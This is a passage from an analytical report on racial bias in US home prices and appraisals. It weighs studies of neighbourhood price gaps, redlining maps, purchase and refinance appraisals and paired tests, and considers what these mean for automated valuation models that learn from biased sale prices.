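In 2022 Rothwell and Perry repeated the analysis with newer data in Brookings' *How racial bias in appraisals affects the devaluation of homes*, this time with sale prices from the real estate brokerage Redfin. Between 2016 and 2020, homes in a neighborhood that was 50% Black sold for 21% less per square foot than similar homes in a neighborhood with no Black residents. The gap in owners' estimates was again 23%. So the gap appears in the prices that AVMs learn from, as well as in what owners and sellers think their homes are worth.

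Rothwell and Perry found no discount in majority-Latino neighborhoods and prices about 6% higher in majority-Asian American ones. They attributed between 9% and 19% of the discount in majority-Black neighborhoods to low appraisals, so most of it would have to come from buyers, lenders or unrecorded differences. They used the same controls as in 2018, which did not include credit scores, so the new estimate does not settle the dispute with AEI.

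### Why the choice of controls decides the answer

Leaving a relevant feature out of a regression biases the result in a predictable way. Suppose homes near water sell for 20% more, and 50% of homes in white neighborhoods are near water, compared with only 10% in Black neighborhoods. A regression that omits proximity to water will report a price gap about 8 percentage points too large (20% × 0.4). Pinto and Peter raise this objection, and the evidence from Jacksonville makes it credible.

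Adding a control can also create bias if discrimination affected the control. In the earlier example, one house sold for $300,000 on Elm Street and another for $255,000 on Oak Street. Suppose prejudice among today's buyers accounts for $15,000 of the $45,000 difference, and the other $30,000 reflects decades of refused loans, which left Oak Street in poor repair and its residents with less wealth and lower credit scores. A regression that controls for credit scores could attribute the $30,000 to credit and estimate the racial discount at $15,000. That estimate is correct for the effect of today's prejudice but is only a third of the total effect of discrimination.

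Credit scores are a further problem because prices affect who lives in a neighborhood. Suppose the whole $45,000 came from prejudice. People with less money would move to Oak Street because they could afford it, and the average credit score there would fall. Low credit scores would then predict low prices in a regression, and could appear to explain the discount even though the discount came first. Peter uses this kind of sorting to explain the results for white tracts, saying that poorer households "end up in less expensive neighborhoods".

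The timing makes this worse, because the control was measured about five years after the values it was supposed to explain. The detailed credit scores that eliminated the gap date from November 2021, while the census data in the original study end in 2016.

Even if the credit score formula ignores race, it can still produce lower scores for people whom discrimination made poorer. But Pinto and Peter are probably right that residents' economic position is partly a proxy for upkeep, tax rates and natural surroundings, which are hard to measure. Controlling for economic position can therefore remove both a real error and part of the effect of discrimination, and the regression cannot separate the two.

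The 22% and 0% estimates are not reliable upper and lower limits, because the original 23 controls include school test scores and the share of homes that owners occupy, both of which past discrimination may have affected. Someone comparing actual prices with those in a world without any past discrimination might reasonably estimate a gap above 22%.

Comparing matched houses still requires these choices. In 2021 Redfin estimated a racial discount of $46,000 and illustrated it with pairs of similar houses in Chicago and Atlanta. Pinto and Peter checked the pairs and found that the two Chicago ZIP codes had median household incomes of about $91,000 and $32,000. In Atlanta, the house in the "majority-Black" ZIP code was in a census tract that was only 24% Black, compared with 19% for the other house's tract.

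### Neighborhood race and home values since 1980

In *The Increasing Effect of Neighborhood Racial Composition on Housing Values, 1980–2015*, the sociologists Howell and Korver-Glenn (2020) found that neighborhood race was a stronger predictor of owners' census estimates of their homes' value in 2015 than in 1980. If today's gap were only a remnant of old discrimination, it should have shrunk over time.

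Howell (2023) describes the method in *Color Coded*, testimony to a federal body that oversees appraisal regulation. The researchers fitted a separate model in each of 107 metropolitan areas and averaged the results, so that price differences between cities would not distort them. They controlled for housing, residents' economic position and local amenities. Howell reports that in 2015, homes in white neighborhoods were worth $246,000 more than comparable homes in comparable Black and Latino neighborhoods. Inman's *A neighborhood's racial makeup impacts home values more now* (2020) gave different figures for the same study, $86,000 in 1980 and $164,000 in 2015. Both accounts report a growing gap, but they disagree on its size, so the dollar amounts deserve little weight.

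Howell and Korver-Glenn also held neighborhoods' earlier values constant. Formerly redlined neighborhoods gained more value when white residents moved in, and neighborhoods that had been white and expensive lost value as Black or Latino residents arrived. An inherited discount alone would not produce this pattern. But new residents often have different incomes from the old ones and may renovate, so the pattern doesn't show how much of the change was a response to race.

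An earlier study by the same researchers used 2015 tax assessments of nearly one million houses in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Before controls, homes in white neighborhoods were assessed at $420,000 more than homes in Black and Latino ones. Controlling for size, features, construction quality and condition reduced the gap to nearly $250,000. Controlling for neighborhood conditions and buyer demand as well still left a gap of $170,000.

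Howell concludes that demand can't explain the gap and that appraisal practice sustains it. Howell measured demand by how fast homes sold and whether they sold at the asking price. These are weak tests, because a house with a low asking price can sell quickly at that price even if few buyers would pay more. Owners' estimates and tax assessments also can't separate what appraisers do from what buyers will pay.

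*Appraised* (Howell and Korver-Glenn, 2022) uses more than 32 million actual appraisals from 2013 to 2021. It reports that comparable homes in 2021 were appraised at an average of $732,000 in white neighborhoods and $361,000 in communities of color. Its controls for the housing itself were the average number of rooms, the share of detached houses and the average year of construction. It did not control for floor area, condition, school quality or crime.

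The comparison is also between entirely white neighborhoods and neighborhoods with no white residents, and few real neighborhoods are at either extreme. Before controls, the averages for neighborhoods that were 0%, 50% and 100% white were $276,000, $542,000 and $808,000. The gaps between these averages are exactly equal, so the figures evidently come from a fitted straight line. The Brookings estimate compares neighborhoods that are 50% Black with those that have no Black residents, which is one reason its gap is so much smaller.

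Howell and Korver-Glenn report that the gap widened by about 75%, from $213,000 in 2013 to $370,000 in 2021. Most of that increase reflects rising prices everywhere. Subtracting the increases they report from the 2021 values gives 2013 values of about $432,000 and $218,000, a ratio of 1.98, compared with 2.03 in 2021. Owners in white neighborhoods gained far more in dollars, which matters for wealth, but the percentage discount hardly changed.

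For the same reason, similar rates of appreciation can't rule out a discount. Peter cites research by Amir Kermani and Francis Wong (2021), who found that homes owned by minorities appreciate as fast as others when the owners avoid financial distress. But if a house always sells for 15% less than it should, it will appreciate at the same rate as other houses.

### The borders of the 1930s lending maps

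A more direct way to find causes is to study a decision that treated similar places differently. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) drew maps that graded neighborhoods from A to D and gave different grades to nearby blocks on opposite sides of a boundary. People on both sides had similar access to jobs and transport, so a gap that opened between the two sides after the maps were drawn might be an effect of the grades.

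Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021), in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, studied borders in 149 cities with census data from 1910 to 2010. They found that blocks a short distance apart already differed before the maps, so a simple comparison would mislead. They dealt with this in two ways:

- They compared the map borders with other boundaries, weighted so that race and housing on the two sides had followed almost identical patterns before the maps. The estimated effect is the extra gap that later opened at the map borders.
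- They looked separately at borders that neighborhood differences did not predict. An official may have drawn some of these just to close off an area on the map. The two sides of these borders had no earlier differences in level or trend.

Lower grades reduced house values, rents and home ownership. Aaronson and colleagues estimate that the maps could account for 40% of the gap in house values between C and D neighborhoods from 1950 to 1980, and about half of the gap along borders between B and C.

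Almost no Black residents lived on either side of the B–C borders before the maps. The gap there therefore can't have opened because of buyers' feelings about existing Black neighbors, but restricted credit can explain it. Many of the estimated effects faded after 1970, around the time Congress passed fair lending laws.

Aaronson and colleagues ran a second test that didn't depend on borders. HOLC mapped only cities with at least 40,000 people, so they compared cities just above that size with cities just below it. House values, rents and home ownership fell in the mapped cities relative to the others. They found no similar gap at an arbitrary cutoff of 25,000.

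### Objections to the map studies

Critics doubt the maps could have had such effects. HOLC drew them after it finished making its own loans and did not release them to private lenders, according to NBER's *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods*. Black households received about 4.5% of HOLC's loans, compared with about 2.5% of private mortgages. *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2022) found that the FHA was already excluding Black neighborhoods before the HOLC maps existed, and that its lending pattern changed little afterward.

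In *The Impact of 1930s Maps of Mortgage Risk on Modern Home Ownership*, Cragun and Barnett (2025) tested the border method using 1940 block records from Birmingham, Alabama. In 2010, households on the lower-graded side of a border were less likely to own their homes than neighbors a couple of blocks away. The same was true in 1940, when the maps were too new to have had much effect. Cragun and Barnett conclude that border studies severely overestimate the maps' effects.

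Their result is a serious problem for studies that only compare the two sides of a border today. It is less of a problem for Aaronson and colleagues, who documented the earlier differences themselves and designed their comparisons around them. The result also covers home ownership in one city, not prices.

The evidence on the FHA is harder to answer because, if lenders rarely saw the HOLC maps, the border estimates may partly capture the effects of FHA decisions about the same neighborhoods. The best evidence against this explanation is the comparison of cities by population, since the FHA had no obvious reason to change its policy at 40,000 people. But that comparison covers only small cities, and the FHA may have treated larger ones differently.

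Restricted credit could lower home values whichever agency was responsible, so the agency's identity matters less for label bias. But the effects faded after 1970, so the maps are unlikely to explain most of a gap that was still above 20% between 2016 and 2020.

### Racial covenants in Minneapolis

Discrimination may also have pushed some prices up, through racial covenants. Aradhya Sood, William Speagle and Kevin Ehrman-Solberg combined the Mapping Prejudice deed records for Minneapolis with present-day house values. Developers may have put covenants on houses that were better to begin with, so simply comparing houses with and without covenants would be unreliable. The researchers instead used the Supreme Court's 1948 ruling, which made covenants unenforceable at a date unrelated to any particular house's quality.

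Houses that once had racial covenants are worth an estimated 3% more today than similar houses that did not, or about $9,000 on a $300,000 house. An automated valuation model that learned this premium from the location would overstate what houses in formerly restricted areas would be worth without discrimination, even if prices elsewhere were correct. Perry and Rothwell argue similarly in the Brookings reply that discrimination creates gains as well as losses, and that neighborhoods with no Black residents may be overvalued.

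### Black and Hispanic buyers may pay more for the same home

Prices also differ depending on who is buying, which studies of neighborhoods leave out. In *Racial and Ethnic Price Differentials in the Housing Market* (2017), Patrick Bayer and co-authors used more than two million sales in four metropolitan areas to compare repeat sales of the same homes. This method removes the effect of permanent features missing from the records, such as a waterfront location.

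"Racial and Ethnic Price Differentials in the Housing Market" found that Black and Hispanic buyers paid about 2% more than white buyers for comparable homes. Buyers' income, wealth and access to credit did not explain the premium. It was similar whatever the seller's race, so prejudice among white sellers is unlikely to be the main cause.

The earlier model of a recorded price needs another term to include this:

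*P* = *P*\* − *d*(*r*) + *πm* + *ε*

Here *m* is 1 if the buyer is Black or Hispanic and 0 otherwise, and *π* is the premium. Suppose discrimination explains the whole gap on Oak Street, where a white buyer would pay $255,000. A Black buyer pays 2% more, or $260,100. That is $5,100 more than the white buyer would pay, but $39,900 less than the $300,000 the home would sell for without discrimination. If the Black buyer later sells to a white buyer in an unchanged market, the Black buyer loses the $5,100.

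The premium also makes the neighborhood discount look smaller than it is. If four in five buyers on Oak Street are Black, such houses sell for $259,080 on average, so the discount appears to be 13.6%, although white buyers would get 15%. An AVM trained on those sales would learn the smaller discount but not the two effects that produced it.

Other evidence points to a smaller premium or none. Freddie Mac's economists found no meaningful racial difference in purchase prices for recently sold homes after adjusting for the homes' features, according to the Brookings reply. A premium of 2% is small enough that differences in data and method could account for the disagreement. Whether the premium exists still affects how to interpret a low appraisal. If minority buyers sometimes overpay, an appraisal below the contract price may be a correct warning, as Peter argues. Otherwise, it is more likely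 to undervalue the home.

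## Do appraisers undervalue homes in minority neighborhoods? Evidence from appraisal records

When an appraiser values a home for a purchase, the buyer and seller have already agreed on a price. Researchers can therefore compare the appraisal with the contract price, two valuations of the same house at about the same time. This avoids many of the disputes over schools, credit scores and waterfronts, since these should affect both valuations. But researchers then have to accept the contract price as correct.

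### What a comparison with the contract price measures

Let *b*(*r*) be any extra markdown that appraisers make because of a neighborhood's racial makeup, and let *u* be the noise in their opinions. Using the earlier model of a recorded price, the appraisal is

*A* = *P* − *b*(*r*) + *u* = *P*\* − *d*(*r*) + *ε* − *b*(*r*) + *u*

and its distance from the contract price is

*A* − *P* = −*b*(*r*) + *u*.

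The discount *d*(*r*) drops out, as it did from an AVM's errors. Studies of purchase appraisals can therefore detect only the bias that appraisers add on top of the price. Suppose discrimination lowered the price of the Oak Street house from $300,000 to $255,000. An appraisal of $255,000 would count as accurate, and one of $250,000 would count as only $5,000 too low. When Howell and Korver-Glenn compared appraised values across neighborhoods, the gap they found included both *d*(*r*) and *b*(*r*), with no way to separate them.

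Even *b*(*r*) is hard to measure. Appraisers see the contract price and often report that figure, so an appraiser who thinks the house is worth $252,000 may still report the contract price of $255,000. Studies of low appraisals would miss that markdown. But a low appraisal may be right if the buyer had agreed to pay too much.

### How often appraisals come in low

Freddie Mac's economists examined 12 million purchase appraisals from 2015 to 2020 in *Racial and Ethnic Valuation Gaps in Home Purchase Appraisals* (2021). Appraisals were below the contract price for 7.4% of homes in white census tracts, 12.5% in Black tracts and 15.4% in Latino tracts. The Reinvestment Fund found a similar pattern around Baltimore from 2013 to 2022, with appraisals also exceeding the contract price more often in white neighborhoods.

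These figures don't account for differences in the homes or their buyers. When Freddie Mac controlled for such differences in 2022, the gap with white tracts was 2.4 percentage points for Black tracts and 2.9 for Latino tracts. *Mind the Appraisal Gap* (Jackson, 2024) reports these estimates and compares them with new ones from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator.

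### Comparing each appraiser with themselves

Grodzicki and colleagues had two advantages over earlier researchers. Their 7.5 million records include appraisals for loans that never closed, which matters because a low appraisal can stop a sale. They could also use anonymous identifiers to follow individual appraisers from one neighborhood to another.

They estimated how the chance of a low appraisal changes with the Black share of a tract's residents. The table compares a tract that is 50% Black with one that has no Black residents. The percentages in the table are relative to the average rate of low appraisals, which is 8.3%.

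| Method | Change per point of Black share | Gap at 50% Black | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls except location and date | 0.107 points | 5.4 points | about 66% |
| Full controls, including the appraiser | 0.038 points | 1.9 points | 23% |
| Full controls, using 1970 racial makeup | 0.022 points | 1.1 points | 13% |

The full controls cover the house, the comparable sales, the local market, and neighborhood traits such as income, education and air quality. Each appraiser also gets a separate baseline, so an appraiser who is strict everywhere does not add to the estimated effect of race. Together the controls remove 64% of the original gap. Neighborhood traits account for about half of that reduction, and differences between appraisers for more than a quarter.

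Part of the gap in low appraisals arises because appraisers who give more low appraisals in general do more of their work in Black neighborhoods. Removing this part makes sense when asking whether an individual appraiser treats neighborhoods differently. But a homeowner who gets a low appraisal is no better off if the appraiser is strict everywhere, and lenders or their appraisal management companies choose who gets the job.

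Some of the controls are the appraiser's own decisions, such as how many comparable sales to use and how much to adjust them. If bias affects those decisions, controlling for them removes part of it from the estimate, so the 23% would understate the effect of race. But unrecorded differences between neighborhoods could make the 23% too high.

### Does the 1970 comparison work?

An appraiser may know things the data don't show, such as that a neighborhood is declining or a nearby school is about to close. If such changes are more common in Black neighborhoods, their effect could appear in a regression as an effect of race.

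Grodzicki and colleagues try to solve this with an instrumental variable, using only the part of today's racial makeup that the 1970 census predicts. Their estimates imply that a tract whose Black share was 10 points higher in 1970 has a share about 5.2 points higher today and about 0.115 more low appraisals per 100. Dividing 0.115 by 5.2 gives the 0.022 per point in the table.

This method works only if a neighborhood's racial makeup in 1970 affects today's low appraisals only through its racial makeup today. Grodzicki and colleagues argue that other, unrecorded influences on appraisals would have faded by now. About two-thirds of the homes did not exist in 1970, and appraisers judged over 99% to be in the condition of a home less than 45 years old. Few of the appraisers were working in 1970. Comparing appraisals with contract prices also removes lasting price differences between neighborhoods.

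Their appendix gives reasons for doubt. They built an index of each tract's economic standing from seven measures, including family income, home values and unemployment. The index's correlation between 1970 and 2015–2019 was 0.53, compared with 0.61 for the Black share of residents. If these correlations declined at a steady rate, they fell every five years by about 7% for the index and 5% for the Black share. The controls include income, education and home ownership, so the index's persistence doesn't refute the method. But if measured economic conditions last this long, some unmeasured ones probably do too.

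The appendix also shows that neighborhoods with larger Black shares in 1970 have since varied more in how their economies changed, with especially many big improvements. Prices in a fast-improving neighborhood can rise above those of comparable sales, which produces low appraisals whatever the current residents' race. The study's price trends are for whole counties, so they would miss much of this, although it also controls for recent contract prices in the tract. Any resulting error nearly doubles in the final step, which divides by about 0.52. The 13% estimate therefore depends on an assumption that the study's evidence only partly supports.

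### What local knowledge suggests about motive

Economists distinguish two kinds of discrimination. In taste-based discrimination, people act on a dislike of a group. In statistical discrimination, they use race to stand in for information they lack. For example, an appraiser might assume that an unfamiliar Black neighborhood has weak demand, and would rely on that assumption less after learning more about the area.

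Grodzicki and colleagues tested this by examining when the effect of race shrinks. Among appraisers with little or no recent experience in a tract, each additional percentage point in the tract's Black share raised the rate of low appraisals by 0.025 percentage points. Among appraisers with more experience there, the increase was 0.010 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Experience elsewhere made almost no difference. The increase was also smaller, at 0.008 points, in tracts with many appraisals in the previous quarter, where appraisers had more recent information.

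The drop is well established, but the evidence that the effect disappears is weaker. The margin of error around the 0.010 estimate runs from slightly below zero to about 0.024, which includes the overall estimate of 0.022. Appraisers also needed only two earlier appraisals in the tract during the study period to count as having "more experience," which is too few to show deep local knowledge.

The pattern still fits statistical discrimination better than a fixed dislike of Black neighborhoods, which a few visits should not change. But contact might reduce prejudice, and an appraiser who works regularly with the same local agents might become more willing to match the contract price. Statistical discrimination is still discrimination, and a seller whose buyer receives a low appraisal loses as much whether the cause is prejudice or ignorance, although better data would help more if it is ignorance.

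### Old comparable sales in rising markets

Most comparable sales closed months before the appraisal. If a similar house sold for $285,000 six months ago and local prices are rising 10% a year, it would sell for about $299,000 today. An appraiser can add the difference, which is called a time adjustment. Without it, the appraisal of a house under contract at $300,000 could be 5% below the contract price.

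Doerner and Susin (2024), in *Underappraisal Disparities and Time Adjustments to Comparable Sales Prices in Mortgage Appraisals*, studied low appraisals using a sample from a federal database of 45 million appraised homes and 228 million comparable ones. Appraisers made time adjustments for only about 10% of properties between 2015 and 2023. They made these adjustments mainly when the appraisal would otherwise have been low, and less often in majority-Black and majority-Hispanic neighborhoods. Doerner and Susin estimate that limited use of time adjustments accounts for as much as 67% of the gap in low appraisals for Black neighborhoods and 49% for Hispanic ones.

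In *Time Adjustment Research Contains Multiple Flaws* (2024), the Appraisal Institute replied that the researchers mistook caution for undervaluation. When prices rise 3% a year, a three-month-old sale needs an adjustment of only 0.75%, and an appraiser may account for that when weighing the comparable sales together. Lenders' reviewers may also pressure appraisers to remove adjustments. These are good reasons for making few adjustments, but they explain why appraisers make fewer in minority neighborhoods only if those neighborhoods have slower price growth, fewer sales or stricter reviewers.

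Time adjustments are also a poor argument against bias, because appraisers choose when to make them. Appraisers may look harder for a way to reach the contract price in white neighborhoods, in which case the missing adjustments in minority neighborhoods are how the unequal treatment happens. But if the adjustments are missing because appraisers lack good price data for those neighborhoods, better data could fix much of the problem.

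### The buyer's race and the critics' objections

The appraiser in a purchase may never meet the buyer, though the contract usually gives the buyer's name. Jackson studied whether the buyer's race affects the appraisal by matching purchase appraisals from mid-2018 through 2020 to federal mortgage application records, which include race.

Black buyers received low appraisals 41% more often than white buyers, and Hispanic buyers 52% more often. These gaps shrank when Jackson compared similar homes in the same county. When the comparison was limited to a single tract, Black and Hispanic buyers were slightly less likely than white buyers to receive a low appraisal. Much of the original gap therefore comes from where people buy.

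The average within tracts combines opposite results from different neighborhoods. Black and Hispanic buyers received fewer low appraisals than white buyers in mostly white tracts, but more in tracts where most residents belonged to minority groups. A general dislike of minority buyers does not easily explain this result, because it should lead to more low appraisals for them in both kinds of tract. Buyers may bid differently in the two kinds of neighborhood, or appraisers may be more likely to doubt a price when the buyer and the neighborhood are both Black or Hispanic.

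Buying in one of these minority neighborhoods instead of a mostly white tract raises the risk of a low appraisal by 1.3 percentage points for white buyers and by about 2.3 or 2.4 points for Black and Hispanic buyers. The increase is nearly twice as large for Black and Hispanic buyers, but the total risk, around 9% or 10%, is only slightly higher. The estimates therefore don't support Jackson's description of minority buyers in these neighborhoods as nearly twice as likely as white buyers to receive a low appraisal.

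Pinto and Peter, who also criticized the Brookings estimate, have two main objections to studies like this. Some contract prices include a seller's concession, such as money toward the buyer's closing costs, so an accurate appraisal can look low. Less experienced buyers may overbid. Pinto and Peter suggest using the share of FHA loans as a sign of inexperience, because FHA borrowers are often first-time buyers.

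Jackson subtracted concessions from the contract price and controlled for the share of FHA loans, residents' income and age, and many features of the homes. Low appraisals were more common where FHA loans were, as expected if inexperienced buyers overbid. But they remained 1.7 percentage points more common in minority neighborhoods, an increase of 18% relative to the average rate, so these objections explain only part of the gap. Jackson does not treat the remainder as proof of discrimination, since appraisers' unfamiliarity with these neighborhoods might also produce it.

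Appraisers' own race doesn't easily explain low appraisals either. Jackson inferred it from their names and found that minority appraisers gave low appraisals more often than white appraisers, including when the buyer was Black or Hispanic. Over 90% of appraisers are white by most counts, but hiring more minority appraisers would not necessarily reduce low appraisals.

### Refinancing, where there is no contract price

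Refinancing replaces a mortgage without a sale, so the appraiser has no agreed price to match. The appraiser also usually meets the owner. Both conditions leave more room for bias. Most news reports of owners who received higher appraisals after a white friend stood in for them involve refinancing. Because these appraisals have no sale price to compare against, researchers usually use an automated valuation model (AVM) as the benchmark.

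*Appraising the Appraisal* (Williamson and Palim, 2022) compares 1.8 million refinance appraisals from 2019 and 2020 with estimates from two of Fannie Mae's automated valuation models (AVMs). One model follows steps similar to an appraiser's, and the other uses machine learning. The table shows the median difference between the appraisal and the AVM estimate.

| Owner and neighborhood | Appraiser-like AVM | Machine-learning AVM |
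|---|---|---|
| White owner, majority-white | +0.42% | +0.65% |
| White owner, majority-Black | +1.84% | +0.63% |
| Black owner, majority-white | −0.58% | −0.39% |
| Black owner, majority-Black | −0.25% | −0.63% |

Relative to the AVMs, appraisers valued white owners' homes slightly higher than Black owners' homes in both kinds of neighborhood. The difference is typically about 1% to 2%, and the largest figure depends on the AVM.

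The gap was clearer when appraisals differed greatly from the AVM's estimates. In majority-Black neighborhoods, appraisals were at least 10% above the AVM for 23% of white owners and 13% of Black owners. Appraisals at least 10% below it were about equally common for both groups. Looking only for undervalued Black-owned homes would therefore have missed most of the disparity. Fannie Mae's reviewers found one possible cause in a smaller sample of overvalued homes from 2021. For white owners in Black neighborhoods, the most common specific problem was that appraisers had used comparable sales from outside the immediate area when closer ones were available. Gentrification could also contribute, if white owners tend to live in the parts of these neighborhoods where prices are rising fastest.

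An AVM is an imperfect benchmark, especially if its accuracy varies by neighborhood. Fannie Mae built both models using its database of more than 54 million appraisals, so any discount that appraisers apply to a whole neighborhood may be in the models too. The comparison is better at detecting whether appraisers treat Black and white owners in the same neighborhood differently than at detecting a neighborhood-wide discount.

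Ambrose, Conklin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Appraiser and Borrower Race Affect Valuation?*, tried to correct this problem. They studied over 220,000 loans that New Century, a large lender to borrowers with weak credit, refinanced between 2000 and 2007. Appraisals generally exceeded the automated valuation model's (AVM's) estimates, but by 0.9 percentage points less for Black owners than for comparable white owners, and by 0.7 points less for Hispanic owners. The gaps were similar regardless of the appraiser's race.

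Ambrose and colleagues then checked the automated valuation model (AVM) against prices in a set of purchases and found signs that it undervalued homes with nonwhite owners. Such an error can hide bias in appraisals. If an AVM values a $300,000 house at $292,000, an appraisal of $289,000 looks only 1% low when it is almost 4% low. After they adjusted the AVM, the gap grew to 3.6 points for Black owners and 2 points for Hispanic owners. The adjustment treats purchase prices as correct, so these figures still leave out any discrimination in those prices.

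An average can also hide much worse treatment by a few appraisers. Ambrose and colleagues estimated the gap for each appraiser separately and found that 4% of appraisers valued Black owners' homes at least 30 points lower, relative to the AVM, than similar white owners' homes. Some of these large gaps are probably due to chance, because many appraisers would have had few Black clients in the data. The loans also come from a loosely regulated period and a single lender that went bankrupt in 2007. When the researchers applied the same approach to purchases, they found no systematic bias against minority buyers.

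Pinto and Peter conclude that racial bias in refinance appraisals is "uncommon and not systemic." According to *Racial Bias by Appraisers Is Uncommon & Not Systemic*, on the trade blog AppraisersBlogs, one of their tests compared appraisals with the values on refinance loans that had appraisal waivers. Appraisals were 0.8% lower for white owners and 1.4% lower for Black owners, a difference of 0.6 percentage points. The estimate for Black owners had a range from 3.2% lower to 0.3% higher, so this test can't rule out a gap of a few percent. Their average gap is close to the unadjusted gaps in the other refinance studies. The researchers disagree more about whether such a gap amounts to systemic bias than about its average size.

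### Did the gaps shrink after 2020?

In June 2021 the Biden administration created a task force on appraisal bias. Ira Goldstein and Gregory Squires (2026) argue in a newspaper column, *Mortgage lending transparency matters more than ever*, that the attention to appraisal bias worked. They write that both undervaluation and overvaluation fell sharply in the early 2020s, nationally and in many metropolitan areas, including Atlanta.

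National figures on low appraisals make this claim hard to accept as stated. National Mortgage Professional's *Appraisal Time Adjustments Are Underused* reports low-appraisal rates of 7% to 9% a year from 2013 to 2020, 15% in 2021 and 12% in 2022. Low appraisals became more common just after the task force began, as home prices rose quickly and the prices of comparable sales lagged behind. They returned to more typical levels in early 2023, when price growth slowed.

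The gap between neighborhoods could still have narrowed, but fear of scrutiny may not be the reason. Fast price growth may have made low appraisals more common in white neighborhoods where they had been rare. Appraisal waivers also peaked in 2021, which changed the mix of homes that still needed an appraisal. The task force did not publish its action plan until March 2022, well after the turning point that Goldstein and Squires identify.

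One test would be whether the gaps widened again after the Department of Housing and Urban Development disbanded the task force in 2025, but Goldstein and Squires note that the Federal Housing Finance Agency has not released annual figures past 2023. A housing law that took effect in July 2026 requires a federal study of whether the government should collect appraisal data and share it with researchers and the public.

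### How a low appraisal changes the recorded price

Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $300,000 for a home, with $60,000 down and a loan for the other 80%, or $240,000. The appraiser values the home at $285,000. The lender will now lend 80% of that, or $228,000, which is $12,000 less. If the loan must stay at 80% of the appraised value, the main possibilities are as follows.

| Outcome | Buyer's down payment | Recorded price |
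|---|---|---|
| The price stays the same | $72,000 | $300,000 |
| Buyer and seller split the difference | $64,500 | $292,500 |
| The price falls to the appraisal | $57,000 | $285,000 |
| The sale falls through | none | none |

An AVM trained on sales gets a different label in each case, although the house is the same. A buyer with enough savings can keep the original price, so the label depends partly on the buyer's wealth.

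*Housing Market Effects of Appraising Below Contract* (Fout and Yao, 2016) measured how often these outcomes occurred, using 285,494 appraisals from 20 large metropolitan areas in 2011 and 2012. It counted an appraisal as low if it was at least 2% below the contract price. After a low appraisal, the price fell in 51% of cases, compared with 8% otherwise, and 32% of sales fell through or took more than 90 days, compared with 25% otherwise. When a low appraisal led to a new price, each extra dollar of shortfall lowered that price by about 50 cents, which corresponds to the $292,500 in the table.

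Renegotiation can help a buyer who agreed to pay too much, but only if the buyer keeps the loan. Jackson found that a low appraisal raised the chance of a loan denial by 3.9 percentage points for white applicants, 4.7 for Hispanic applicants and 5.6 for Black applicants, after controlling for credit scores, debts and other loan details. A lost sale therefore affects both who buys the house and which price enters the records.

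Low appraisals probably have a small direct effect on average prices. Freddie Mac's figures imply about five more low appraisals per 100 in Black tracts than in white ones. If half of these reduce the sale price, and the reduction is 6%, the average in Fout and Yao's data, recorded prices in Black tracts would be about 0.2% lower overall, or around $500 on a $300,000 house. Brookings estimates the total discount in half-Black neighborhoods at 21%.

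Rothwell and Perry attributed 9% to 19% of that discount to low appraisals, or 2% to 4% of a home's price. To have an effect that large, low appraisals would have to build on one another, with each reduced price serving as a comparable sale for the next appraisal. This could happen, but most appraisals in Black neighborhoods still meet or exceed the contract price and so do little to hold prices down. Low appraisals might instead be most common where something else has lowered prices. Writing for Brookings, Rothwell and Perry themselves note that buyers may be biased against Black neighborhoods, and that commercial property there also sells at a discount, although different people and firms value it.

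Sellers may also ask for less because they expect a low appraisal. The appraisal would then match the contract price, and appraisal records would show no gap even though past low appraisals had reduced the price.

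## Paired tests and individual complaints of appraisal discrimination

A paired test checks whether appraisers react to a homeowner's race. Two appraisers value the same home, each after meeting someone presented as its owner, who is Black in one visit and white in the other. Fair housing groups have long run similar tests on landlords, real estate agents and lenders.

CUNY's *Testing the Market* describes paired testing as holding everything constant except race. That is possible with a rental agent, who can meet both testers. But an appraiser would recognize a home on a second visit, so the testers have to hire two appraisers, who may well disagree whatever the owner's race. A single pair of appraisals can't show whether a difference comes from bias or ordinary disagreement.

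### The Baltimore tests

*Faulty Foundations* (Lilien, 2022) reports the results of seven paired tests that the National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC), which campaigns for fair lending, ran in the Baltimore area. Four interracial couples took part, using their own homes. For each test, NCRC picked two appraisal companies at random from Google's business listings and scheduled the visits as close together as it could. Only one partner was home for each visit, and the couple first put away photographs, art and anything else that might reveal the other partner's race.

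Six tests produced two valuations each. The white partners' valuations totaled $2,418,000 and the Black partners' $2,377,000, an average difference of $6,833 per home, or 1.7%. Two homes more than account for this difference. One was valued at $350,000 for the white partner and $310,000 for the Black partner, and the other at $553,000 and $507,000, respectively. Across the remaining four homes, the Black partners' valuations were $45,000 higher in total.

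The same appraiser valued both of those homes. After the appraiser valued the Black owner's home at $310,000, NCRC arranged a second job for the appraiser in the same neighborhood, this time with a white owner, and the appraiser valued that home at $553,000. The difference could be a sign that this one appraiser was biased, or it could be chance, since the homes were different.

Lilien gives individual figures only for these two homes, but combined with the totals, they imply that the six gaps had a standard deviation of at least $28,000. The margin of error around the $6,833 average therefore runs at least from about $23,000 in the Black partners' favor to $36,000 in the white partners' favor, so the tests don't establish that appraisers valued the homes differently because of race.

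The differences in service were more striking. One appraiser inspected a Black partner's home and never delivered a report. Another took nearly 11 weeks to deliver a Black partner's report, while no white partner waited more than 22 days. When NCRC hired the slow appraiser again with a white owner, the report arrived in 17 days. Still, if chance decided which partner had the bad experience in each of these two tests, it would be the Black partner both times in one case out of four.

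Appraisers who met Black partners also chose comparable sales that were, on average, 39% farther from the home than those chosen by appraisers who met white partners. They were hardly more likely to choose sales from areas with a larger Black population than the home's own area, choosing six such sales compared with five.

The only test in a majority-white neighborhood was the one with the missing report, so all six complete pairs came from other neighborhoods. But publicized complaints often involve Black owners in mostly white neighborhoods, according to a presentation published by the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA). An appraiser there can lower a valuation by using sales from a Black neighborhood nearby, and the Baltimore valuations couldn't test for that.

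### How many pairs a test would need

Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the difference between two appraisals of the same home, and let *δ* be the average amount by which appraisers mark down a home because its owner is Black. For an 80% chance of detecting the markdown at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about

*n* = 7.85 × (*σ*/*δ*)²

pairs. The Baltimore homes were worth about $400,000 on average, so a standard deviation of $28,000 is 7%. The true figure could be higher.

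| Average markdown | Pairs needed if *σ* is 7% | Pairs needed if *σ* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 385 | 785 |
| 2% | 97 | 197 |
| 3% | 43 | 88 |
| 5% | 16 | 32 |

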